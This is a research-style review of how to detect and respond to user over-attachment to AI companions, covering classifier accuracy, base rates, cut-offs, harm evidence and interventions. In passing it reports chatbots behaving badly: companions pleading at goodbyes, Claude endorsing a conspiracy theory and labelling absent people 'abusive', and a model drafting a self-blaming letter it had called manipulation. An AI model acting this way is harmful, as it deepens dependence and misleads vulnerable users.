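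The 96% agreement within one level is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". The 350 ratings come from only 50 conversations, with 50 ratings for attachment and 50 for reliance. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra conversations that earlier classifiers had rated severe, which gave them enough serious cases but made the sample unlike ordinary traffic. Because there was only one human labeller, there is no way to tell whether two people would have matched each other more than 74% of the time.

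EmoClassifiers also work in two steps. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If a relevant one gives a positive result, narrower classifiers check for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the AI using a pet name. Phang and colleagues used them to make about 36 million classifications over more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations. They describe the results as statistics about patterns of use, not precise descriptions of individual interactions. Their published prompts would need testing before anyone used them to flag individuals.

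The message-by-message version also tends to flag long conversations, because a single flagged message flags the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 18% of 20-message conversations and 87% of 200-message conversations. Heavy users would then be flagged more often simply because they write more.

Phang and colleagues correct for conversation length by calculating the chance that at least one of *K* randomly chosen messages is flagged. For a conversation with *N* messages, of which *m* are flagged, the score is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*), where C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With *K* set at 10, a conversation with one flag in 100 messages scores 0.1 instead of 1. When they applied this correction to the four-week trial, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, though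 the overall pattern stayed similar. The correction suits comparisons between groups better than decisions about one person, because a single sincere remark in a very long chat also gets a low score.

### Recognising subtle abuse

A screen for controlling messages depends on the model recognising control when nobody has named it. Most of the evidence comes from questions about human partners. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies and concluded that general-purpose chatbots answer questions about partner and sexual violence accurately. But someone who asks what coercive control is has already named it. An expert review cited by Chang and colleagues, however, rated most answers from four models about abuse through technology as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe.

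Chang and colleagues' own test is closer to what a screen needs. In their script, a woman writes that she was wrong to refuse to share her location. She asks for help with a letter in which she apologises, takes the blame and promises to do what her boyfriend wants, but she doesn't mention abuse. The researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages. They coded whether the model wrote the letter and, separately, whether its reply described the boyfriend's behaviour as controlling, countered her self-blame and treated the decision as hers.

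GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Recognising manipulation did not always lead to refusal. In one English reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash called the boyfriend's argument a form of manipulation, then drafted a letter agreeing to turn on location sharing.

Identifying controlling behaviour matters more for a classifier than refusing the request, so a model that writes poor replies might still label transcripts well. The differences between languages are more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues' donors were English speakers, Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and Sharma and colleagues validated their ratings on English ones. We can't tell from these results how well a classifier would work in Chinese or Arabic, so a builder needs labelled transcripts in every language the screen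 will cover.

The boyfriend's excuse made a difference too. The models refused more often if he claimed to be protecting her, but not if he said an earlier partner had cheated on him. A classifier might likewise fail to flag a companion that explains its demands by saying it has been hurt. A builder can check for this by giving the classifier the same demand with several different excuses.

Models can also label behaviour as abusive on weak evidence. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", although it had only the user's account. A test set for controlling behaviour therefore needs plenty of messages that are rude, jealous or sad without being controlling.

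The label should also stay the same when the genders in a story are swapped. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) uses 475 Reddit posts to test this. The posts come from people who may not yet have recognised their situation as abuse. The researchers kept only posts with one clear victim, one clear perpetrator and a stated gender for each, so these posts are clearer than most real accounts. A builder could run the same check by changing an AI boyfriend to an AI girlfriend and nothing else.

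These studies concern human partners, and a model may do better or worse when the controlling party is a chatbot. Of the four systems above, only EmoClassifiers has a separate classifier for an AI that makes clingy demands, and Phang and colleagues don't report how accurate it is.

### How a good score can mislead

A high score may be based on very few people. The detector for distress about losing the AI scored 0.95 on examples from only two conversations. If the conversations came from two different people, the detector was tested on each person's messages using positive examples from the other. It might miss a third person who expresses the same distress by going quiet.

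The perfect score for detecting that a user feels less alone is even weaker evidence. Recall for that code was always 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that the test contained only two positive messages. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such scores are weak evidence of how a classifier would perform on other users. Builders should report how many people's messages were labelled with each code, and estimate uncertainty by resampling people instead of messages.

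Synthetic dialogues solve the shortage of examples but create other problems. Claude both wrote and judged the 30 dialogues for the parasocial-cue evaluator, so the same assumptions about parasocial relationships may have shaped the dialogues and the judgments. Each dialogue had only 20 messages, and the evaluator typically flagged the parasocial ones within the first three. Attachments that take months to form are unlikely to be so obvious. In one dialogue, the evaluator flagged an opening message in which the user complained that the media lies and called the chatbot the only source they trusted. That could be distrust of the news and have little to do with attachment. The evaluator caught all ten parasocial dialogues, but ten are too few to establish high sensitivity, since the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 69%.

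The evaluator's mistakes are more informative than its perfect score. Ten of the dialogues contained a flattering chatbot but no parasocial relationship. The evaluator wrongly flagged six of these when a flag needed three votes out of five, and nine when it needed only one. At the one-vote threshold, it also flagged three of the ten ordinary dialogues. Synthetic chats can reveal confusions like this one between flattery and attachment, but they can't show how often a classifier will be right about real users.

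Real chats go out of date as companions change, sometimes quickly. The chats donated to Nguyen and colleagues were written between August 2023 and August 2025, and Phang and colleagues analysed conversations from late 2024. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut by about 80% the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance, compared with the version it had released that August. When a user tells the newer model that they prefer talking to AI, it is supposed to encourage contact with people. The user will probably respond differently than if the chatbot had replied warmly to the compliment, so an update can change both sides of the transcript.

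The classifier models also change. A newer one may label more accurately, but it may also be stricter or more lenient, so the number of flags could change sharply even if the users haven't changed. A builder can separate changes in the classifier from changes in the conversations by keeping one fixed set of labelled transcripts for comparing classifiers and labelling a new set after each major update to the companion.

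## Setting the cut-off when over-attachment is rare

Over-attachment is much rarer among real users than in a test set, so a classifier that tests well can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Before choosing a cut-off, a builder has to work out what share of flags would be correct given how common over-attachment is among the product's actual users.

### Why most flags can be wrong

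Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value from three numbers. One is prevalence, the share of people who have the condition.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all people who are both true cases and flagged. The bottom adds the share that the screen flags by mistake.

The Madrid screen for control by phone and email had a sensitivity of 47.1% and a specificity of 99.1%, and 10.7% of the women surveyed had been abused. The table shows the results for 100,000 people with the same sensitivity and specificity, first at the Madrid prevalence and then at 0.15%, OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show potentially heightened emotional attachment.

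| Per 100,000 people | Prevalence 10.7% | Prevalence 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10,700 | 150 |
| True cases flagged | 5,040 | 71 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 804 | 899 |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 7% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because most people are non-cases in both columns, but there are far fewer true cases to find. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A screen this accurate would flag about 8.7 million of them each week, 8.1 million wrongly. (The example borrows only the screen's accuracy. Its two questions weren't written to detect attachment to a chatbot.)

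The 7% is uncertain because only four women in the Madrid study were false positives. Hernández García and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 97.5% to 99.6%, which would put the predictive value between 3% and 15%. For half the flags to be right at this prevalence, specificity would have to be about 99.93%. To show that with 95% confidence, a builder would have to test more than 4,200 unaffected people without a false positive.

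### How common is over-attachment?

Platformer calculated in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that OpenAI's 0.15% came to about 1.2 million people a week at the time. OpenAI's 2026 update has no newer figure for attachment. The most recent estimates, published by Anthropic, come from the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated in December 2025.

Companion apps probably have much higher rates, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many of their users are over-attached. Two studies give indirect figures. In the donated chats studied by Nguyen and colleagues, annotators recorded dependency as a harm in six of 114 conversations. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions, and found emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5% of them and no mention of harm in 71%.

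| Product or group | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Weekly users with potentially heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Messages with signs of it | 0.03% |
| Claude | Conversations with severe attachment | 0.08% (1 in 1,200) |
| Claude | Conversations with moderate attachment | About 0.2% (1 in 450 to 500) |
| Claude | Conversations with severe reliance | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
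| Character.AI and Replika | Donated conversations with dependency as a harm | 5.3% |
| Reddit companion community | Posts reporting dependency or addiction | 9.5% |

Rates per conversation or per post can't be converted into rates per person. One attached user may have dozens of conversations, which raises the rate per conversation, but many of those conversations may show no sign of attachment, which lowers it. People who donate chats or post about an AI partner are also unlikely to be typical users.

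The estimate for ChatGPT depends on a detector too, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its sensitivity or specificity. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, because otherwise false positives alone would exceed that share. But the true rate could be well below 0.15%, or above it if the detector misses many cases. OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of rare cases means tolerating some false positives, and that its estimates may change substantially.

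Questionnaires give much higher figures than logs. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which 8.3% reported heavy dependence on chatbots. That is about 55 times OpenAI's figure, though it is unclear whether the 8.3% refers to all students or only to the 45.8% who used chatbots. Students may also depend on a chatbot for coursework without being attached to it.

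If 5% of a companion app's users were over-attached, 73% of the users flagged by a screen with the Madrid accuracy would be over-attached. If only 1% were, that share would fall to 35%. The same classifier could therefore be useful on a companion app but nearly useless on a general assistant if over-attachment is much rarer there.

A builder should estimate prevalence in their own product, using the same definition as the screen. On a general assistant, a random sample of 2,000 users would include only about three cases, too few for a reliable estimate. It is more efficient to have people label samples of both flagged and unflagged users, then weight each group by its real size. The estimate will also need updating. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment, and of conditions such as attachment, became more common between late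 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether behaviour had changed or only the mix of people giving feedback.

### From a balanced test to real messages

The same problem affects detectors that label single messages. The precision Nguyen and colleagues report applies only to their test mix of four negatives to each positive, but their appendix contains enough information to calculate precision at natural rates.

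Suppose a test has *N* positive messages and 4*N* negative ones, and the detector has precision *p* and recall *r*. It finds *rN* of the positives. Since a share *p* of its flags are right, it must raise *rN* ÷ *p* flags altogether, of which *rN*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* are wrong. Dividing the wrong flags by the 4*N* negatives gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ 4*p*

The best detector for distress about losing the companion or seeing it change had a precision and recall of 95.5%. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 1.1%. Annotators found this behaviour in 27 of 12,726 user turns, or 0.2%. On those turns, the detector would find about 26 of the 27 and wrongly flag about 143 others, so its precision would fall from 95.5% to 15%.

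That figure is probably too pessimistic, because half the negatives in the test showed another behaviour from the list, compared with fewer than one in ten in the full set of chats. On the most favourable assumption, that every false alarm in the test came from one of these harder negatives, the detector would wrongly flag about 27 real messages and its precision would still be only 49%. The detector for being hurt after a conflict with the AI, which had a precision and recall of 0.778 in the test, would have a precision of about 3%, or 12% on the same assumption.

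A detector that raises no false alarms in testing can still have low precision on real messages. The best detector for claims that the AI is irreplaceable raised none, so the formula gives a false-positive rate of zero. But its recall was 0.917, or 11 out of 12, so the test probably had only 12 positive messages and at most 240 different negative ones across the five test sets. With no errors in 240 messages, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and at that rate the detector's precision on real messages would be about 9%.

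### Combining messages into a judgement about a person

Nobody should flag a user because detectors like these picked out one message. A rule that requires several signs can be much more specific. Suppose an unaffected user writes 50 messages a week for 12 weeks, and the detector wrongly flags 1.1% of messages at random.

| Rule for flagging the user | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| One flagged message at any time | 99.9% |
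| Three flagged messages in one week | 20% |
| Three flagged messages in a week, in three different weeks | 0.13% |

If OpenAI's estimate is right, even the strictest of these rules would wrongly flag nearly as many people as there are true cases among ChatGPT users. It would also miss someone who writes one desperate message a week. Real errors aren't random, since a user with a melodramatic style may set off the same detector every week. A builder therefore has to test the rule on people's whole histories rather than calculate its accuracy from single messages.

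A cut-off based on the number of coded messages is less likely to flag people who write little, and one based on their share of all the user's messages is less likely to flag people who write a lot. Among the 72 conversations in which Nguyen and colleagues found any of their 14 behaviours, the median number of coded messages was four and the highest was 294. These made up between 1.4% and 100% of the user's messages, but a high share may only mean that the chat was very short. The number of separate weeks with a sign is usually a better measure than either, provided the builder also requires a minimum amount of history. For someone with only one or two sessions, the screen should return "not enough history" instead of a negative result.

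Counting weeks means keeping sensitive records about users across sessions, so an operator should store only the codes and dates that the rule needs.

Signs of different kinds should also count for more than repeated signs of one kind. The woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study who felt she had no one else to vent to also treated her chatbot as a friend, told it that she would hold it responsible if a break-up went badly, and suggested that they date instead. Together these messages are more worrying than four friendly ones. Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that treating the AI as a companion is most informative alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress.

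Any rule is provisional until tests show which combinations of signs predict later harm. A reasonable starting point is to require at least two kinds of sign, including one that shows a negative effect on the user, such as abandoned plans or a failed attempt to stop.

Change over time is useful additional evidence. If a user who wrote about missing the companion once a month now does so every day, that is stronger evidence than a steady monthly remark. But someone whose problem began before the log did may show no change, so the screen shouldn't require a rise. The builder should also compare each user's change with the average across users, to allow for the effects of software updates.

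### Adding a stricter second check

A screen can also work in two stages, with a broad pass over everyone and then a stricter check of those the first pass flags. In this made-up example, 0.15% of 100,000 users are over-attached. The broad pass has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the stricter check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

| | After the broad pass | After the strict check |
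|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged, of 150 | 135 | 108 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 4,993 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.6% | 68% |
| True cases missed | 15 | 42 |

The strict check raises the predictive value from 2.6% to 68%, but it also raises the share of true cases missed from 10% to 28%. Running the strict check alone on everyone would miss 30 cases and give a predictive value of only 11%.

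These figures assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the strict check uses the same messages and a similar prompt, it may make the same mistakes as the broad pass. If it cleared only 90% of the wrongly flagged users instead of 99%, about 500 would remain flagged and the predictive value would be 18%. The strict check therefore needs different evidence, such as session dates, a longer stretch of history or the user's answers to a few direct questions.

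Cases missed in the broad pass can't be recovered later, like the relevant conversations that Sharma and colleagues' cheaper model discarded. Missing them may be acceptable when estimating rates across a population, but it matters more when the flag is used to get someone help.

A builder can sometimes use the same kind of detector for a strict second check. In Nguyen and colleagues' test for distress about losing the companion, Kimi without worked examples raised no false alarms but found only 73% of the positives, while Gemma with random examples found 95% and raised a few false alarms. Gemma could screen broadly and Kimi could check what Gemma flags, though both would still make any mistakes caused by the text itself.

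### Choosing the cut-off

A builder can't take the cut-off from a published questionnaire, because a total of graded answers about the past year doesn't correspond to any count of flagged messages. Many newer measures of dependence on AI also have no cut-off. Chen and colleagues, for instance, analysed their four-question measure in Guangzhou without a high-risk threshold.

The Madrid screen used the same questions and scoring for both age groups, but its predictive value was 95.2% among women aged 18 to 24 and 57.1% among those aged 25 to 29. Abuse was slightly less common in the older group (9.1% against 11.9%), which explains almost none of the gap. If the screen had been as accurate for the older women as for the younger women, its predictive value at 9.1% prevalence would still have been 94%. The questions worked less well for the older women, but only seven of them screened positive,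 so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

A new cut-off should depend on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the chance that the person is a true case exceeds this threshold:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a flag is worth acting on when its chance of being right is above about 5%, so a flag with a 7% chance qualifies. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A miss is only as bad as the harm that acting would have prevented, so it matters little if the response doesn't help anyone.

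The three PHQ-9 cut-offs for depression show how costs and prevalence work together. Their sensitivities were 100%, 74% and 48%, and their specificities 79%, 93% and 99%. Applied to 10,000 companion users, a screen with that accuracy would give these results:

| Cut-off | Missed, at 5% prevalence | False alarms, at 5% | Missed, at 0.15% | False alarms, at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,995 | 0 | 2,097 |
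| 15 | 130 | 665 | 4 | 699 |
| 20 | 260 | 95 | 8 | 100 |

At 5% prevalence, lowering the cut-off from 20 to 15 finds 130 more cases and adds 570 false alarms, so 19% of the extra flags are correct. The change is worthwhile if a miss is at least 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.15% prevalence, the same change finds four more cases and adds about 600 false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than 150 times as bad. A builder should judge the change by the share of extra flags that are correct. The share of all flags that are correct is higher because it includes the most obvious cases.

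The harm from errors depends on what happens after a flag. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a false alarm can do harm if it interrupts a relationship the user finds supportive, and that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. One screen may therefore need several cut-offs, with a low one for a gentle question and a much higher one for anything that restricts the user.

Deciding how to weigh false alarms against missed cases is a value judgement. The operator shouldn't make it alone, and Nguyen and colleagues want users and relevant experts to take part. The operator has a financial reason to set the cut-off too high, because a false alarm may drive away a paying customer, while an over-attached user who isn't flagged keeps paying. Publishing the cut-off and the assumed weights would let outsiders check for this.

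## Checking flags against harm and choosing a response

A classifier can match its human labellers perfectly and still flag people who are doing well. Before acting on a flag, an operator needs evidence that flagged users come to harm more often than other users, and separate evidence that its response helps them.

### Which behaviours went with harm

In the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 72 of 114 conversations (63.2%) contained a reliance behaviour, but only 12 (10.5%) contained a visible harm. Even if all 12 were among the 72, only one in six conversations with a reliance behaviour would contain a visible harm, so a single reliance behaviour is a poor reason to intervene.

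Some behaviours may be better warning signs than others. The researchers counted how often each of the five most common behaviours occurred together with a harm. Treating the AI as a genuine companion ranks first, largely because it is so common. Dividing each count by the behaviour's total number of instances changes the order.

| Behaviour by the user | Instances | Pairings with a harm | Of which "dependency" | Other pairings per 100 instances |
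|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 27 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Shares private life | 608 | 26 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Depends on it for emotional support | 178 | 25 | 11 | 7.9 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 21 | 11 | 5.0 |
| Defers to it on emotional judgements | 87 | 20 | 6 | 16.1 |

The last column leaves out the harm code "dependency" because it overlaps with the behaviour of depending on the AI for support, which makes it partly circular. Dependency accounts for 40 of the 119 pairings, and annotators recorded it in six of the 12 conversations with a harm. Without it, between six and 12 conversations would have a visible harm.

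Deference has the highest rate with or without the circular pairings, and sharing one's private life has the lowest, which supports recording disclosure without scoring it. But the pairings come from only 12 people, so one or two talkative users could have produced the whole ranking. The same harm also often counts under several behaviours. For example, annotators recorded dependency 19 times, but it appears in 40 pairings.

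Some of the harms also have little to do with over-attachment. One woman felt bad after a chat made her realise she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, a realisation that may have helped the relationship. A man whose wife had cheated on him was distressed because Replika responded to the news by asking his name. A flag on his account would not have helped him, because the problem was the chatbot's reply.

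### Attachment, regret and approval

Sharma and colleagues had far more data and a narrower definition of harm. They rated how far a Claude conversation *could* distort someone's beliefs or choices, and also looked for signs that it had, which they called "actualized" disempowerment. For example, some users acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The model detected actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%.

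Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the share with signs of actual harm rose at each step up the attachment scale. It also rose with reliance, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest associations with actual harm. This is the best available evidence that attachment severity ratings are informative about harm.

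This is still limited evidence for a companion screen. The harms measured are false beliefs and regretted actions, and they leave out lost sleep, abandoned friendships and failed attempts to stop. The same model rated attachment and harm from the same conversation, so a user who writes openly about everything is more likely to be rated as both attached and harmed. A user who regrets a message but never tells Claude isn't counted as harmed, so Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual harm as a lower bound.

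Users' approval is a poor guide to which conversations are safe. Among conversations that users chose to submit as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The finding concerns distortion rather than attachment, but it should worry any operator that tunes a companion on ratings. If a company tested a response to over-attachment by asking whether users liked it, it might well drop a response that worked.

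### The missing study

No published study seems to have linked companion transcripts to clinical interviews and then followed the users. Nguyen and colleagues call for prospective research that combines chat histories, session times, self-reports and information about people's offline lives. A study that could settle whether flags predict harm would go roughly as follows:

1. Recruit companion users who agree to share their full, dated histories, and fix the classifier and its cut-off beforehand.
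2. Have clinicians interview flagged and unflagged users without knowing which is which. The interview covers sleep, work or school, contact with other people, and attempts to cut down.
3. Repeat the interviews after six and 12 months, including with people who have left the app.
4. Check whether the flag predicts later harm better than simpler information does, such as hours of use or how lonely and depressed the person was at the start.

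Several hundred people would be enough for such a study. If harm occurred in 20% of flagged users and 10% of the others over a year, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40% dropped out, the study would need to enroll about 330 per group. Finding enough flagged users would be much harder on a general assistant than on a companion app.

Good prediction still wouldn't justify screening, because a flag might correctly identify people who are going to have a bad year even if the operator can do nothing to help them. Testing whether a response helps requires a second study, which randomly assigns flagged users to the response or to the ordinary product. Research on partner violence shows why this second study matters.

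### What happened when clinics screened for partner violence

Three randomised trials tested whether women do better when a clinic asks about abuse and acts on the answer. They are MacMillan and colleagues' *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence in Health Care Settings* (2009), Klevens and colleagues' *Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life* (2012), and Hegarty, O'Doherty and colleagues' *Screening and counselling in the primary care setting for women who have experienced intimate partner violence* (2013).

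| Trial | Women followed | What the intervention provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan, Canada | 707 who reported abuse | The clinician saw the positive screen and decided what to do | Abuse recurred in 46% of screened women and 53% of the others, a difference that chance could explain |
| Klevens, United States | 2,708 clinic patients | A computerised screen and a list of local services | No difference in quality of life after a year |
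| Hegarty, Australia | 272 who were afraid of a partner | Trained doctors, told of the result, offered up to six counselling sessions | No difference in quality of life, safety planning or overall mental health, but fewer women with symptoms of depression |

In MacMillan's trial, one group of women completed the Woman Abuse Screening Tool before seeing the clinician, who then received any positive result. The other group completed it after the visit, when it could no longer affect their care. Over 18 months, quality of life improved slightly more in the group screened before the visit. However, more than 40% of the women dropped out, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for this. The women reported no harm from being asked.

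A third group in Klevens's trial received the list of services without screening, and did no better or worse than the screened group or the group that got neither. In Hegarty's trial, every woman had already screened positive, so it tested the response to a positive screen rather than the screening questions. It offered the most help of the three trials and was the only one with a clear benefit, though that benefit was in a secondary outcome.

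The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force nevertheless recommended screening in 2025, because questionnaires can identify abused women and some programmes of ongoing support, mostly for pregnant women and new mothers, have reduced violence. The recommendation pairs screening with ongoing support that has several components, provided directly or by referral. Brief advice and lists of services have generally not worked.

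Many operators would probably respond to a flag with a pop-up and a phone number, which is close to what Klevens and colleagues tested. Their result means that an operator can't assume that telling people where to find help will benefit them, though it doesn't prove that a pop-up would fail for companion users, whose problem is different. The operator should choose the response first, test it together with the screen, and leave out the screen if there is nothing useful to offer.

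Operators have one advantage over doctors because they can rewrite the companion. A doctor who discovers that a patient's husband is controlling her can't change how he behaves.

### Responses from mild to severe

The mildest response is to change how the companion behaves. If a companion pleads with users when they say goodbye, the operator should fix that for everyone, without needing to flag any user. Changes for particular users can match the code. When someone keeps deferring to the AI, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it ask for the user's own judgement before recommending anything, or offer several possibilities instead of one answer. When a user begins to treat the companion as irreplaceable, it can bring up other sources of support. If the flag is wrong, these changes inconvenience the user very little.

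A prompt to the user is a little more intrusive because it interrupts the conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. These depend only on time, so they will reach the novelist as well as the user who can't stop. A question based on the codes would be more specific, such as whether the user has been skipping plans in order to chat. The user's answer would also provide evidence that the transcript lacks. There is little reason to expect reminders alone to do much, because ChatGPT often mentioned human connection during the four-week trial and heavier users still reported less contact with other people.

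Human help is the response that resembles clinical care, but the user has to be able to get it. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her chatbot about her problems, and it encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford one. The advice was reasonable, but it reminded her of what she couldn't have. A free session with a counsellor would have helped her more.

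Operators can also involve someone the user knows. In February 2026, OpenAI was planning to let adult users name a trusted contact. In cases of over-attachment, the user should decide each time whether to involve that person, because the situation is seldom an emergency and the contact may be part of the problem. For example, an abusive partner could insist on being the contact.

Restricting access, by capping use or closing the account, is the most severe response and the hardest to justify. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. One woman in their own study told her companion that it had helped keep her alive. The annotators also recorded several harms in her conversation, so screening might well flag her, and cutting off her access could be dangerous. In Sharma and colleagues'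 study, users whom the classifier rated as severely reliant already worried about message limits.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that automated detection alone should never trigger a high-stakes response, which seems right because many flags can be wrong. A person should review the case before any restriction, and the user should be able to appeal. A gradual reduction that the user has agreed to is much safer than a sudden block. Children are a partial exception because an operator may decide not to offer them romantic companions at all, which doesn't require detecting attachment.

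### How OpenAI's replies changed

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on changing a chatbot's behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after the October 2025 update. Another language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a harder test for its August 2026 models, in which a simulated user keeps talking and the grader checks every reply. It also gives separate scores on stricter standards for users under 18.

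| Test of emotional reliance | Model | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts, 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.507 |
| Difficult prompts, 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | 0.976 |
| Simulated conversations, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 0.989 |
| Simulated conversations, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.961 |
| Simulated conversations, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 0.965 |
| Under-18 standards, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 0.937 |
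| Under-18 standards, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.921 |
| Under-18 standards, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 0.927 |

The increase from 0.507 to 0.976 is large, but the starting score was low partly because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The 0.507 therefore doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encouraged dependence. Scores from the three tests also can't be compared.

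The August 2026 models scored slightly lower than the model they replaced. OpenAI considers the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol within the test's normal variation, and it saw no increase in bad replies on emotional reliance when it tried the model with real users. A score of 0.961 means about one reply in 26 broke the rules. If those replies were spread at random, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one. The true share is likely lower because bad replies probably cluster in the worst conversations, but there can still be a fair number of bad conversations when the score per reply is high.

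OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated conversations and on the under-18 standards for emotional reliance. On the simulated conversations, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as the models they replaced. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists further updates for October. A builder who relies on one of these models therefore has to repeat the test with each version.

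These scores all measure what the chatbot writes, not whether users became less dependent, slept better or saw more of their friends. OpenAI could find out more easily than almost anyone, since it already compares models on live traffic. It would need to take a random sample of users on each version and ask them a few months later about their lives.

### Objections to acting on a flag

Users may suffer if a companion suddenly becomes distant. Many Replika users did when the company removed erotic role-play. The woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study who credited her companion with keeping her alive also complained that it no longer sent her messages, flowers and poems. An operator that made a companion more distant because a user was attached would cause the most pain to the people it meant to protect.

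The companion can stay affectionate without being possessive. For example, it can accept a goodbye without pleading, or sound pleased that the user is seeing a friend. Where users will notice a change, the operator can announce it in advance and phase it in. Some users will be attached to the possessive behaviour itself, so the operator should expect some distress and plan support for it.

Labelling someone as over-attached also carries a stigma. The label implies a view about how people ought to find comfort, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may weigh most on people with few other sources of it. A disabled man who can't easily leave home may have made a sensible choice in relying on an AI companion. The companion can avoid much of the problem by describing what the user wrote without naming a condition. For example, it could say, "You've mentioned cancelling plans three times this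 month. Is that working for you?" and leave the judgement to him.

Privacy is harder to protect. Finding a pattern requires software to read months of intimate conversation, including details about partners and relatives who never agreed to this. Even if the operator already stores the chats, screening adds a risk because it produces a label showing that a user is lonely and easily persuaded. Without the label, someone would have to read thousands of messages to learn this. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an operator could reuse such labels for personalisation or to increase engagement.

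OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one way to limit the record. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not attachment. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Because some notes contained errors, a similar system for over-attachment should let users see and correct what it records.

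Asking users to opt in would respect their privacy best, but those with the most serious problems may be the least likely to agree. Opt-in screening is still the better default for over-attachment, at least until someone shows that the screen helps. The case for reading everyone's chats is much stronger for suicide risk, because a person can die within hours if a sign is missed.

The last objection is that OpenAI is judging itself. It writes the policy on emotional reliance, builds the test, supplies the grading model and publishes the result. It also benefits when people use its products more. In August 2026, it removed the limit on text conversations for free users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Many users will find that convenient, but it also removes an interruption that used to end some long sessions. OpenAI did publish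 scores that had gone down, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't tell what it chose not to measure.

Researchers have ties to the industry too. Two of the four people on Sharma's team work at Anthropic. One of the senior researchers on Nguyen's team sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being, and a Google award paid for part of the work. The researchers disclose these ties, and there is no sign that they affected the results, but both of the main codebooks for reading transcripts come from teams with links to companies that sell chatbots.

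Independent auditors with access to real transcripts would help, as would publishing the prompts, cut-offs and results of any experiment. Operators have a legal reason not to screen, because an injured user's lawyer could use a flag the company didn't act on as evidence that it knew of the risk. Unless the law requires screening, it will probably remain rare among the companies whose users need it most.

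### What the law requires

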